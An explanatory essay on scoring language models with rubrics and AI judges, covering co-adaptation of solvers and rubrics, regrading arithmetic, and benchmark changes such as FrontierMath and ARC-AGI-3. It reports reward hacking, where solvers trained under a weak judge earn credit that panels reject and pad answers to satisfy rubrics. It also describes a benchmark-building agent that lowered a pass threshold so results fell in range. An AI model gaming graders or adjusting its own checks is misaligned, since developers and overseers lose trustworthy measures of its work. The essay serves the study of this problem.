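# When a solver and its grading rubric adapt to each other: telling better work from easier measurement

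## How a solver is scored against a rubric, and why rubrics get changed

A rubric is a written list of criteria for marking a piece of work. Rubrics come from education, and AI developers now use them to mark the output of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the practice, defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria, each of which a marker can check separately.

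Rubrics matter most on open-ended tasks, which a program can't grade the way it can compare a mathematical answer with the known result or run code against tests. To judge whether a reply to a patient is accurate, complete and safe, for example, developers give the reply and a rubric to a second language model, which scores the reply. Developers use these scores to compare finished systems. They also use them as a target for an optimization procedure, which repeatedly changes a system and keeps the changes that raise the score.

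Some developers now also revise the rubric during this process. A score can then rise because the work got better or because the rubric became easier to satisfy.

### One question, five criteria

In an invented example, a user writes, "I get tension headaches. What can I take for them?" The model that answers is the *solver*. The *judge*, usually another language model, reads the answer and scores each criterion 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. The solver recommends ibuprofen, gives the usual dose and the interval between doses in plain words, and adds nothing else.

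| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Names paracetamol or ibuprofen as a first choice | 3 | 1 |
| Gives the adult dose and the interval between doses | 3 | 1 |
| States the maximum daily amount | 2 | 0 |
| Tells the user to see a doctor before taking anything | 1 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 1 | 1 |

The score is the sum of weight times verdict, divided by the sum of the weights:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

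Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $e_i$ is the verdict on it, so the answer scores (3 + 3 + 1)/10 = 0.7. The solver's *pass rate* is its average score over a set of test questions. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses this formula with yes-or-no verdicts; other systems let the judge return fractions.

Rubrics that also list faults need a further rule for counting them. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, gives faults negative points and divides the total by the positive points only. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead credits an answer for each fault it avoids and divides by the points for all criteria, including faults. The same answers from one small model score 0.212 by the first rule and 0.474 by the second, so a rubric score is hard to interpret without knowing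 the formula, as well as the rubric and the judge.

Physicians' time is expensive, and a training set may hold tens of thousands of questions, so a language model often writes the rubrics too. The model or prompt that writes them is the *rubric generator*. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe describes a project in which two OpenAI models wrote between 7 and 20 criteria for each question, working from a reference answer. The *internal score* is the score under the rubric used during optimization. To find out whether the optimization helped, researchers usually hold out a second, fixed rubric, the *gold rubric*, and score with it only at the end. "Gold" refers to the rubric's role, and its criteria may still be wrong.

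### The case against freezing the rubric

A fixed rubric keeps scores from the start and the end of a run on one scale, but it can become less useful for training as the solver improves. A common training method samples several answers to the same question and shifts the solver toward those that score above the group's average. Once every sampled answer names ibuprofen or paracetamol, the first criterion adds 0.3 to every score and no longer affects the comparison. If every answer meets all five criteria, they all score 1.0 and the method has no score differences to learn from, however much the answers still differ.

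Answers with the same score may differ in ways that matter. No criterion in the table concerns people who should avoid ibuprofen, so an answer that warns users with stomach ulcers scores no higher than one without the warning. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) use a missing contraindication warning as an example in *DecoEvo*. They argue that as the solver corrects the errors the rubric covers, the remaining errors may concentrate in whatever the rubric omits, where it gives no optimization signal.

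A solver can also exploit a fixed rubric. Wolfe argues that detailed criteria reduce this risk by making a judge more reliable. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, measured how much of the risk remains. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions, each with its own fixed rubric. Within each subject, the runs differed only in the judge. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers against the same rubrics but took no part in training, so any gap between its score and the training score came from the judge. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects.

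Both real improvement and exploitation can raise the training score. To separate them, the researchers looked every 25 iterations at the criteria for which the solver had just begun to earn credit, and computed the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N J}{\sum w\,N}$$

$N$ is 1 when the training judge credits a criterion it did not credit at the previous checkpoint, and $J$ is 1 when the whole panel rejects it.

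Under the weak judge, the training score kept climbing while the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The panel's own score in medicine rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by iteration 250, then slipped to 0.360 by iteration 450, so the solver did improve for about half the run. The HealthBench score followed the same pattern, rising from 0.214 at the start to 0.293 at iteration 200, then falling to 0.277 at iteration 450. (The paper reports this loss as 25% of the earlier gain, but its own figures give about 19%.) Under the strong judge, the exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score held at 0.316. Solvers with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same climb under the weak judge as the original 7-billion-parameter solver.

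The judges made 53,447 mistakes across the four runs, and these fall into three classes of similar size. In 36% of cases, the judge passed a compound criterion on partial evidence. An example would be giving the headache answer all three points when it stated a dose but no interval. In 35%, the judge treated something the answer implied or omitted as stated. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea, or mere relevance to the topic, in place of the precise claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

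A better judge does not help with what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical solver trained under the strong judge with the same model before training. The panel of three models preferred the trained solver on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% without it. Answers had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. On seven-point scales, completeness had risen by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics' weighting may explain this, since 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something, and only 8.6% to criteria against errors or unwanted content. Criteria for safety disclaimers, like the "see a doctor" line in the headache rubric, gained most, from 25.6% satisfied to 60.4%.

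I would not lean too hard on that reversal, if only because the judges without a rubric still had instructions.

 

Those instructions were to count false claims and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. They are in effect a second, coarser rubric with the penalties that the first one lacked, so part of the result follows from the instructions themselves. The panel is also not clearly better than the strong judge. Against pass-or-fail labels from medical experts, the panel's members scored 79.7 to 80.9 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. The strong judge scored 80.2 and the weak one 76.3. Some of the 15–21% exploitation under the strong judge may therefore be disagreement between judges of similar accuracy. Each configuration also ran only once. The finding about the weak judge has firmer support, since HealthBench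 uses physicians' criteria and a different judge, though the late drop there is small.

The study also tested a warning sign that needs no panel. The researchers put the rubric into the solver's prompt, sampled answers, and compared the probability the solver assigned to those answers with and without the rubric in the prompt. The difference shrinks as the solver learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it saw it. In all four runs, this measure was at its best within 100 iterations of the panel score's peak, whereas the weak judge's score was highest at the end of the run. However, the measure does not detect an incomplete rubric. Under the strong judge, it kept improving to the end, even though judges without a rubric rated the answers from those runs worse.

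This rise and fall has a precedent in work on reward models, which are models trained to predict human preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let one large reward model stand in for human raters, trained smaller ones on its preferences, and optimized a language model against the small ones. The large model's score, the "gold" score, first rose and then fell. Under reinforcement learning it followed

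$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized model has moved from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. Larger proxies gave better gold scores. How the amount of preference data enters the formula remained open, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak because both the proxy and the gold model stayed fixed throughout.

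### When the rubric moves too

Developers can respond to a faulty rubric in several ways. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* leaves the criteria unchanged but removes a random subset at each training step, so that the solver does not keep optimizing against the same list. Other methods revise the rubric as the solver changes, on the grounds that criteria written in advance miss failures that only appear later.

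With that last approach, the internal score depends on both the solver and the rubric generator. As Chen, Song and colleagues point out, we cannot tell from the average alone whether the solver got better or the rubric got easier. The risk of confusing the two is greatest in a *score-coupled update*, where a procedure accepts a rubric change because it raises the current solver's score, since weakening a criterion may be the easiest way to raise it.

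A related difficulty arises in co-evolutionary algorithms, which breed two populations, such as programs and test cases, and score each by its results against the other. Popovici, Bucci and colleagues (2012), in *Coevolutionary Principles*, observe that these algorithms lack an explicit measure of quality, so it is hard to tell whether a run is progressing. The two populations may cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, or settle into a stalemate at a mediocre level. One may also beat the other so thoroughly that the results no longer separate good individuals from bad, much as a saturated rubric no longer separates answers. The stalemate resembles *co-adaptation*, in which solver and rubric fit each other better without necessarily fitting the task better. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the same danger in current AI training, where model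 and evaluator often converge on shared blind spots.

Some writers use "score decoupling" for the fault in which the internal score diverges from the quality of the work. *Score-quality gap* is a clearer name. Chen, Song and colleagues use the similar term *score-decoupled update* for a remedy, a rubric change that the procedure proposes and accepts without using the solver's average score as the objective.

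The headache answer, which scored 0.7, shows how different events can produce similar gains. Suppose first that the solver exploits a fixed rubric by adding "do not exceed the daily limit" without giving the limit. A lenient judge credits the third criterion, and the score rises to 0.9.

Now suppose the solver changes nothing, but the rubric drifts toward it because the rubric generator rewrites the third criterion as "gives some idea of how much to take". The old answer already does that, so it also scores 0.9.

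A justified repair can look much like drift. A physician might well decide that people don't need to see a doctor before taking anything for an occasional headache, and remove the fourth criterion. The unchanged answer then scores 7/9, or 0.78, and the increase is justified. If the physician also adds a criterion of weight 3 on who should avoid ibuprofen, the same answer drops to 7/12, or 0.58. Distinguishing repair from drift requires evidence about the criteria themselves, such as the physician's reasons, because the direction of the score change is not enough to tell them apart.

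## Why pass rates cannot be compared once the criteria change

With equal weights on the five headache criteria, the ibuprofen answer scores 60% because it meets three of them. If the third criterion drifts as before, so that it requires only some idea of how much to take, the same answer scores 80%.

A harder rubric can hide progress in the same way. Suppose the solver learns to state the maximum daily amount, so its new answer would meet four of the five original criteria. Meanwhile, the developer replaces "uses plain language", which every answer met, with "says who should avoid ibuprofen", which the new answer doesn't meet. The new answer meets three of the five current criteria and scores 60%, the same as the old answer did under the original criteria.

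Subtracting a pass rate on one list of criteria from a pass rate on another is like subtracting marks from two different exams.

### Splitting a gain by regrading

The usual remedy is *regrading*, in which the developer keeps the answers and scores them again under a different rubric or judge. Suppose a solver's score rose from 60 to 80 during a run in which the rubric also changed. The developer can grade the answers from the start and end of the run under both versions of the rubric, which gives four scores.

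| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Old solver | 60 | 77 |
| New solver | 64 | 80 |

The reported gain runs along the diagonal, from 60 to 80, so it includes changes to both the solver and the rubric. If the developer changes the solver first, the score rises 4 points under the old rubric (60 to 64), and regrading the new answers under the new rubric adds the other 16 (64 to 80). If the developer changes the rubric first, the unchanged old answers gain 17 points (60 to 77), and the new solver adds only 3 (77 to 80).

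Neither order is more correct, so a common compromise is to average them. Write $S_{ab}$ for the score of solver $a$ under rubric $b$, with $o$ for old and $n$ for new:

$$\Delta_{\text{solver}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(S_{no}-S_{oo}) + (S_{nn}-S_{on})\right]$$

$$\Delta_{\text{rubric}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(S_{on}-S_{oo}) + (S_{nn}-S_{no})\right]$$

The two shares always add up to the reported gain. Here the solver accounts for 3.5 points and the rubric for 16.5.

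The average is a poor summary when the two orders disagree badly. In the example with the original five criteria, the developer might replace "tells the user to see a doctor" with "says who should avoid ibuprofen", both of which the old answer fails. If the solver then learns only to say who should avoid ibuprofen, the old answer scores 60% under both rubrics, and the new answer scores 60% under the old rubric and 80% under the new one. The solver's share is 0 or 20 points, depending on which change is counted first, and the average of 10 describes neither. It is therefore better to publish all four scores than just the split. Even the four scores can't distinguish a useful lesson that the old rubric missed from pointless co-adaptation, because they would be identical if the new criterion were "opens with a friendly greeting" and the solver had learned to greet people.

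Regrading requires the developer to keep the old answers. Without them, the recorded 60 and the new solver's 64 and 80 still give the 4-and-16 split, but the 77 can't be obtained. All four scores must also come from the same judge, which is hard to ensure when the judge is a commercial model that its provider may change without notice. The anonymous paper *EPC* (2026), a protocol for measuring how a judge's preferences shape an agent, therefore calls for recording the judge's version, access point and date with every measurement. Regrading the old answers on the same day as the new ones is safer still. Some systems instead erase their old scores whenever the grader changes.

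A solver share of three or four points may also be noise, because a score near 60% on 100 pass-or-fail questions has a standard error of about five points. Comparing the two solvers question by question reduces this uncertainty. If the solver reads the rubric before it answers, the developer has to run the old solver again with the new rubric instead of regrading its stored answers, because it would have answered differently.

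### When the rubric's share is a correction

Even a rubric share as large as 16.5 points out of 20 does not prove that the rubric got worse. It may come from a justified repair, such as dropping the "see a doctor" criterion from the headache rubric.

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic checker that penalized a correct edit. The Microsoft researchers used SpreadsheetBench v2, a benchmark in which AI agents build or repair business workbooks. The benchmark's own checker compares each submission with a reference workbook and passes it if every cell the task asked to change matches the reference and, in the researchers' setup, at least 99.8% of the other cells are unchanged.

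One task asked an agent to audit a leveraged-buyout model, including replacing typed-in values that should be formulas. The agent replaced a typed-in rate of 0.053 with a link to the debt schedule, where the workbook computes the same value. The checker found all 21 target cells correct but failed the task because it counted 46 unwanted changes among 4,436 cells, the first of which was this link. A judge using a RubricCraft rubric, which accepts equivalent live links, gave the same file full marks. Another judge, using a rubric that a model had written from only the task and the source workbook, gave it 57.5%, taking marks off mostly for omissions that the researchers did not verify. The same file therefore scored 0%, 57.5% and 100% under different criteria, and the highest score looks like the fairest, at least for that cell.

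RubricCraft is a procedure for finding and repairing faulty criteria. It first collects several attempts at the same task, ideally from different model families, since attempts that all succeed or all fail reveal little. A judge marks each attempt on each criterion and must cite its evidence. An analyzer, also a language model, then compares the attempts and looks for four kinds of defect: criteria that fail good work, differences between attempts that no criterion covers, criteria that give every attempt the same verdict, and criteria that the judge can't settle from the evidence.

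Suppose the task is to add a column of totals. One agent writes formulas and another pastes in the computed numbers. A rubric that checks only the column's label and values scores them equally, although the pasted totals will be wrong as soon as someone edits the numbers being summed. This gap in the rubric becomes obvious only when someone compares the two workbooks. If a criterion gives every attempt the same verdict, that is only a warning sign, because the criterion may be a necessary safety rule that every competent agent follows.

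A fixer then edits the faulty criteria. The total number of points stays constant, which preserves the scale but not the difficulty. If the attempts were saved, the procedure regrades them, so any change in score comes from the rubric or the judge's variability and not from a new solution. The procedure accepts the rubric once most attempts pass the validation checks and any remaining defect would move the grade by less than 0.8 on a four-point scale. The accepted rubric is then frozen and used for all later evaluations.

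Hasanbeig and colleagues do not treat score changes as evidence of a rubric's quality, but they report that their repairs did not inflate scores. Among 39 repairs of genuine defects, the grade fell in 13, rose in 12 and stayed the same in 14. The median change was zero and the mean was +0.16 on the four-point scale, or 4 points out of 100.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the solver in that run made a new attempt after every repair. Each comparison is therefore between an old attempt graded under an old rubric and a new attempt graded under a new one. These are the two diagonal cells of the regrading table. The other two, the old attempt under the new rubric and the new attempt under the old rubric, are missing.

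In a separate experiment, the researchers stored the workbooks that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, had produced for 242 tasks. A judge then graded them three times under each of four sets of rubrics. In the table, the 105 "wrong" workbooks are those in which fewer than 80% of the target cells match the reference.

| Rubrics | Mean grade | Wrong workbooks passed |
|---|---|---|
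| Written by a model from the task and source workbook | 89.6% | 47.3% |
| RubricCraft's first draft | 84.2% | 32.7% |
| Draft repaired using one model's attempts | 85.0% | 32.1% |
| Draft repaired using attempts from three model families | 86.0% | 40.6% |

The mean score for the same 242 workbooks varies by 5.4 points depending on the set of rubrics used, while grading them three times with any one set gave means within 0.9 points of each other. The set that gave the highest mean also passed the most wrong workbooks, so its higher score mostly reflects leniency.

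The effect of the repairs is harder to judge. The gains of 0.8 and 1.8 points over the first draft are averages across all tasks, and most rubrics never changed. The repairs based on one model altered 30 rubrics in a slightly larger set of 259 tasks, and those based on three model families altered 29. If the unaltered rubrics contributed nothing to the difference, the altered ones must have raised grades by at least 6 and 15 points on average, respectively. "No inflation" is therefore a fair description of the benchmark average, but it is much less certain for the tasks whose rubrics changed.

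Some of that rise was probably deserved. Reviewer agents examined 19 of the 20 rubrics that only the three-family procedure had changed within the cohort. They judged 11 of the repairs to be improvements, 4 to be regressions and 4 to be neutral, and they found that the reference workbook itself was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks. At least one regression made the rubric accept a mistake that all three solvers shared. On these tasks, the repaired rubrics passed 61% of Astra's "wrong" workbooks, compared with 11% for the first draft, but "wrong" here means in disagreement with a reference that was often faulty. The reviewers were also language models, and the procedure had validated its repairs on the same workbooks that the researchers later graded. Regrading measures the rubric's effect well enough, but a person or a model has to inspect the cells to determine whether that effect was a correction.

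Scores in the experiment also depended on how the workbooks were saved, which was separate from both the solver and the rubric. The agents had saved their workbooks without computed values, so the judge sometimes worked out the formulas and sometimes read old numbers left over from the input file. With the same judge and the same rubric, one correct workbook received 1.6 out of 4 in one grading and 4 out of 4 in the other two. When the researchers recalculated every workbook before grading, the share of verdicts that flipped under the RubricCraft rubrics fell by 7 to 8 percentage points, and the share of wrong workbooks that passed fell by 16 to 18 points. A developer who changed the file format between two evaluations could easily mistake an effect of that size for progress.

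### Graders and pass marks

Scores can also differ when the criteria stay the same and only the grader or the pass mark changes. In *Benchmark Factory*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) measured both effects at Meta. Their system uses an AI agent to build coding benchmarks from code changes that Meta's engineers have already merged. A coding model receives the title and summary of a change and writes its own patch. GPT-5.5 compares this patch with the engineers' version and scores it from 0 to 100. The patch passes if it reaches a threshold, which was between 60 and 80 in the benchmarks the team accepted.

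On two companion benchmarks, of 105 and 150 tasks, the team also graded the patches with Claude Opus 4.8, a model from a different company. Opus ranked the coding agents in the same order as GPT-5.5 but scored them about 11.5 points higher. If a developer graded last year's agent with GPT-5.5 and an identical agent this year with Opus 4.8, the agent would appear to have improved by about that much, whereas using either grader for both would show no gain.

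The threshold can matter even more. On 52 tasks, with the threshold at 60, between 64% and 73% of each model's patches passed. When the researchers lowered it to 10 without changing the grader's scores, 98% to 100% passed. Anyone with the stored scores can recompute the pass rate at a new threshold without calling the grader again. The researchers did this for one benchmark on which the best model was passing too often to leave room for better ones. They raised the threshold from 60 to 75, recomputed the results from stored scores, and confirmed them with a new run on held-out tasks.

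Rankings may be as unreliable as pass rates, because ranking known models correctly is weak evidence that a grader measures the right thing. Shahidi and colleagues tested some deliberately broken graders. One read only the agent's own account of its work and never saw the code. It passed 90% to 96% of patches, yet its average scores put all five pairs of stronger and weaker models in the right order, presumably because stronger models also write more convincing reports. A grader without the engineers' patch to compare against also ordered all five pairs correctly.

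Those graders were detectable because their pass rate was very high. The agent that builds the benchmarks may accept a benchmark only if stronger models beat weaker ones by at least five points and every pass rate is between 10% and 85%. But even this check fails if the threshold can be chosen freely, because the grader that never saw the code meets both conditions at a threshold of exactly 94.

The agent ran into a version of this problem during development. One model scored 0% because its name was misconfigured. The agent mistook the zero for low ability and lowered the threshold from 80 to 60 to bring the pass rates into the permitted range. Three models' pass rates then fell within 1.2 points of each other. The benchmark was still accepted, but the team later retracted it. The agent may now change the threshold only after trying every other repair, and it may change the grader only with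 evidence from outside the benchmark. The models under test were not learning from the results, so there was no feedback loop between solver and rubric, but lowering the threshold carried much the same risk as a score-coupled update.

### The same problem on two public benchmarks

Two of the most quoted AI results of 2026 involve a change of measurement. In one, the benchmark's owner corrected faulty problems, and in the other, the owner tested the same model under two sets of conditions. Neither involves a solver and rubric adapting to each other, but the same arithmetic applies when they do.

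FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organization Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Grading uses no rubric. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and the answer earns one point or none. In May 2026, the best score on the original Tier 4 was 48%. On 12 June, Epoch replaced the problem set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected problems and 7 deletions, which reduced the set from 50 problems to 43. Across all tiers, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

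Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which announced the new version of FrontierMath, reports that models rank in much the same order on it but score higher across the board. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on the original Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, and about 72.5% on the corrected set, according to a secondary source, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

The published counts allow a rough check. Epoch keeps all but two of the Tier 4 problems private and normally scores models on the private ones, which numbered 48 before the correction and 41 after it. A score of 35.4% is 17 out of 48. If GPT-5.5 answered the untouched problems as before and solved all 12 corrected ones, it would reach 29 out of 41, or 71%. The reported 72.5% is slightly higher, so either the figure is imprecise or the model did slightly better by chance on the rerun. Even so, the score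 could arithmetically rise by about 35 points with no change in the model.

The same reasoning limits how much of the gap between the two records the correction can explain. The May record of 48% corresponds to 23 out of 48 problems. On the same assumptions, the model that held it could have solved at most 35 of the 41 problems in the corrected set, or 85%. Astra solved 40. The correction could therefore explain as much as 37 of the roughly 50 points between the records, but not the last five problems. A better comparison uses the corrected set for both models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on it in June, solving 36 problems, four fewer than Astra.

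An earlier correction shows when stored answers can be regraded. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. In one, the grader was wrong, so Epoch regraded the stored solutions and found that five model configurations had been right. In the other, the problem statement was wrong. Regrading answers to the faulty problem would not have helped, so Epoch gave the corrected version to every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and two solved it.

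The second benchmark is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games run by the nonprofit ARC Prize. The player has to work out each game's rules, and the score depends partly on how few moves the player needs. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. Each score came from a different *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize's testing policy describes the Standard harness as a minimal interface that works the same for every company's models and carries forward the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

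The two headline scores also come from different reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. The 62.7% is from the maximum setting and the 99.9% is from the "high" setting. ARC Prize published scores for every setting under both harnesses, and the scores at the two extreme settings form another two-by-two table.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
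|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

From the lowest score here to the highest is 63.4 points. Raising the effort first accounts for 27.5 of them and leaves 35.9 for the harness. Switching the harness first accounts for 61.5 and leaves 1.9 for the effort. In the invented example the two orders differed by a single point, and here they differ by more than 25. The question "how much does reasoning effort help?" has no single answer, because effort helps a great deal when the model keeps losing its earlier thoughts and hardly at all when it keeps them. (Even under the Standard harness, the relation is uneven. Low effort scored 17.5%, well below no effort.)

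OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which it published in July, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. It recommends testing models with the settings customers use. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness, arguing that a common interface allows a fair comparison between companies and that a future general intelligence should manage without special help. Both positions are reasonable because they address different questions, and ARC Prize now reports both results with labels.

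The labels are easily lost. After Astra's release, people compared its 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an apparent gain of 92 points. But Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mismatch and adds that the outlet's own launch coverage made the same mistake. Under the Standard harness for both models, the gain is 55 points, which is still very large. The comparison lacks Sol's score on the same games under the Provider Adapter. Regrading cannot supply that score because a harness changes how the model plays, so somebody would have to run the games again.

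## An experiment in which rubric changes were chosen by the solver's score

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues built a system called Score-Coupled Co-Evolution as a control for their own method in *DecoEvo*. The system revises a solver and a rubric generator in turn, and it keeps a revision of the rubric generator if the solver's average score goes up. The researchers then graded the finished solver's answers under gold rubrics.

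### Two text documents and a frozen model

This experiment optimizes a solver and a rubric generator by rewriting their instructions, without changing any model's weights. Both use the same language model, but each has its own *skill*, a text document of instructions. The solver reads its skill before it answers a question. That skill might include the line "when you recommend a medicine, state the maximum daily amount". The rubric generator's skill contains principles for writing rubrics, such as "for questions about medicines, include a criterion on who should avoid them". The generator uses these principles to write a separate rubric for each question.

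The same model also acts as the judge and proposes the rewrites, with a different prompt for each role. Chen and colleagues ran the whole experiment three times, once with each model: GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small open-weight models from Alibaba.

Their solver-only baseline comes from *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026). In that method, a frozen model attempts a batch of tasks, and an optimizer model reads the successes and failures and proposes a limited number of edits to the skill. The frozen model then tries the edited skill on held-out tasks, and SkillOpt keeps the edits only if the score strictly improves. GPT-5.5's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.8 to 82.3 on separate test questions. The scoring used exact-match accuracy or each benchmark's own score and never changed, so an easier test can't explain the rise.

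Open-ended tasks have no exact match to check, so Chen and colleagues adapted the baseline. Their version of SkillOpt keeps the initial rubric generator throughout and edits only the solver's skill. Write $J(s,g)$ for the average score of a solver with skill $s$ under the rubrics that a generator with skill $g$ writes. The procedure accepts a new solver skill $s'$ when

$$J(s', g) > J(s, g) + \varepsilon$$

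where $\varepsilon$ is a small margin. Both solvers answer the same questions and face the same stored rubrics, so the comparison is fair.

Score-Coupled Co-Evolution applies a similar test to the rubric generator. Chen and colleagues describe it in words, and in its simplest form the procedure accepts a new generator skill $g'$ when

$$J(s, g') > J(s, g)$$

Now the solver stays the same and only the rubrics differ. Apart from random variation, the entire rise in score therefore comes from the change in rubric, and the rule selects for that rise.

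In other respects, the control matches the researchers' main system. Both start from the same skills, update the solver in the same way, revise the generator on the same schedule and use the same validation questions. On HealthBench with GPT-4o, each made about 9,100 model calls per run and used 41.7 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), roughly twice as much as SkillOpt. Even the proposed rubric changes come from the same source, a pair of audits that look for requirements the rubrics omit and for differences in quality they miss. Every proposal is thus an attempt to repair a fault, and only the rule for accepting it differs. (The match is between procedures. Once two runs have accepted different edits, their later audits examine different rubrics and propose different repairs.)

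### Why the rule favors criteria the solver already meets

The headache rubric had a total weight of 10, and the ibuprofen answer scored 0.7 on it. Suppose the solver still gives that answer, and someone proposes four changes to the rubric, one at a time.

| Proposed change | Does the answer meet the criterion? | New score | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "says who should avoid ibuprofen" (weight 3) | No | 0.54 | No |
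| Add "recommends a medicine sold without a prescription" (weight 3) | Yes | 0.77 | Yes |
| Delete "states the maximum daily amount" (weight 2) | No | 0.88 | Yes |
| Delete "uses plain language" (weight 1) | Yes | 0.67 | No |

The rule rejects the safety criterion and accepts one that nearly repeats the first line of the rubric. It also accepts the removal of the maximum dose. None of this requires a model that wants an easy rubric, since it follows from how a weighted average works. If a rubric has total weight $W$ and the answer scores $S$, a new criterion with weight $w$ and verdict $e$ changes the score by

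$$\frac{w\,(e - S)}{W + w}$$

This is positive only when $e > S$, whereas deleting a criterion raises the score only when $e < S$.

In the experiment, an edit to the generator's skill affects the rubrics for many questions at once. Suppose a new principle adds a contraindication criterion to every rubric about medicines. Roughly speaking, the average score rises only if the solver meets that criterion more often than it meets the existing ones. A criterion that the solver meets 70% of the time can therefore be accepted when the average is 60%, but not when it is 89%. Choosing edits by the solver's score is most likely to reject new, harder criteria when the solver has nearly mastered the old ones, which is when a rubric most needs them.

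The solver might learn to give the missing warning if the rubric required it, and its score would then recover. But the test comes before the solver can learn this, so the criterion never enters the rubric. Because the judge then reports no failures on the criterion, the solver's skill gains no instruction about it, and the solver still fails it the next time somebody proposes it.

The rule would also accept a justified repair, such as dropping the "see a doctor" line, but it cannot distinguish that from deleting the maximum dose.

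### Results under gold rubrics

Chen and colleagues optimized separate solvers on HealthBench, on WritingBench, which covers many kinds of writing task, and on ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions. They then tested the medical solver on a clinical benchmark, LLMEval-Med, and the writing solver on EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, without further optimization on either. Each result is an average over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 100. With GPT-4o, the results were:

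| Method | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med | WritingBench | Creative Writing | ResearchQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 40.9 | 56.5 | 62.8 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 61.2 |
| SkillOpt (solver only) | 41.7 | 57.6 | 63.9 | 80.5 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Score-Coupled Co-Evolution | 40.3 | 53.0 | 63.5 | 79.2 | 65.1 | 60.2 |

Score-Coupled Co-Evolution used twice the computation but produced a solver that was worse on average than the untouched model. Across all three models and five benchmarks, it scored below SkillOpt in 13 of 15 cases and below the untouched model in 7.

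Most of the score-coupled system's losses are small. Twelve of the 13 range from 0.1 to 1.8 points, and the largest is 4.6 points below SkillOpt, on LLMEval-Med with GPT-4o. From the published spread between runs, I estimate that 10 of the 13 losses are more than twice their standard error, so most are unlikely to be luck, and that the two cases in which the system scored higher are within the noise. On average, it scored below SkillOpt by 1.5 points with GPT-4o, 0.8 with Qwen3-4B and 1.0 with Qwen3-8B.

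The score-coupled system did worse than no optimization in 7 cases, but that count makes the comparison look worse than it is. Four of the seven involve GPT-4o, and five are on the two benchmarks that the solver had not been optimized for. With both Qwen models, the score-coupled system's average stayed slightly above that of the untouched model, by 0.5 and 0.2 points. For those models, score coupling erased most of the modest gains from solver-only optimization, which were 1.3 and 1.2 points.

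These scores also depend on a language model's judgment of whether each answer meets the gold rubric. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a macro-F1 of 0.709 for HealthBench's official grader, GPT-4.1, measured against physicians' verdicts. That is about as well as the physicians agreed with each other. The paper also found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases that at least two of them had marked, with disagreement concentrated among borderline answers. On a much smaller sample of 52 conversations, *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports scores of 0.667 to 0.674 for model graders, somewhat below the physicians' mutual agreement of 0.728.

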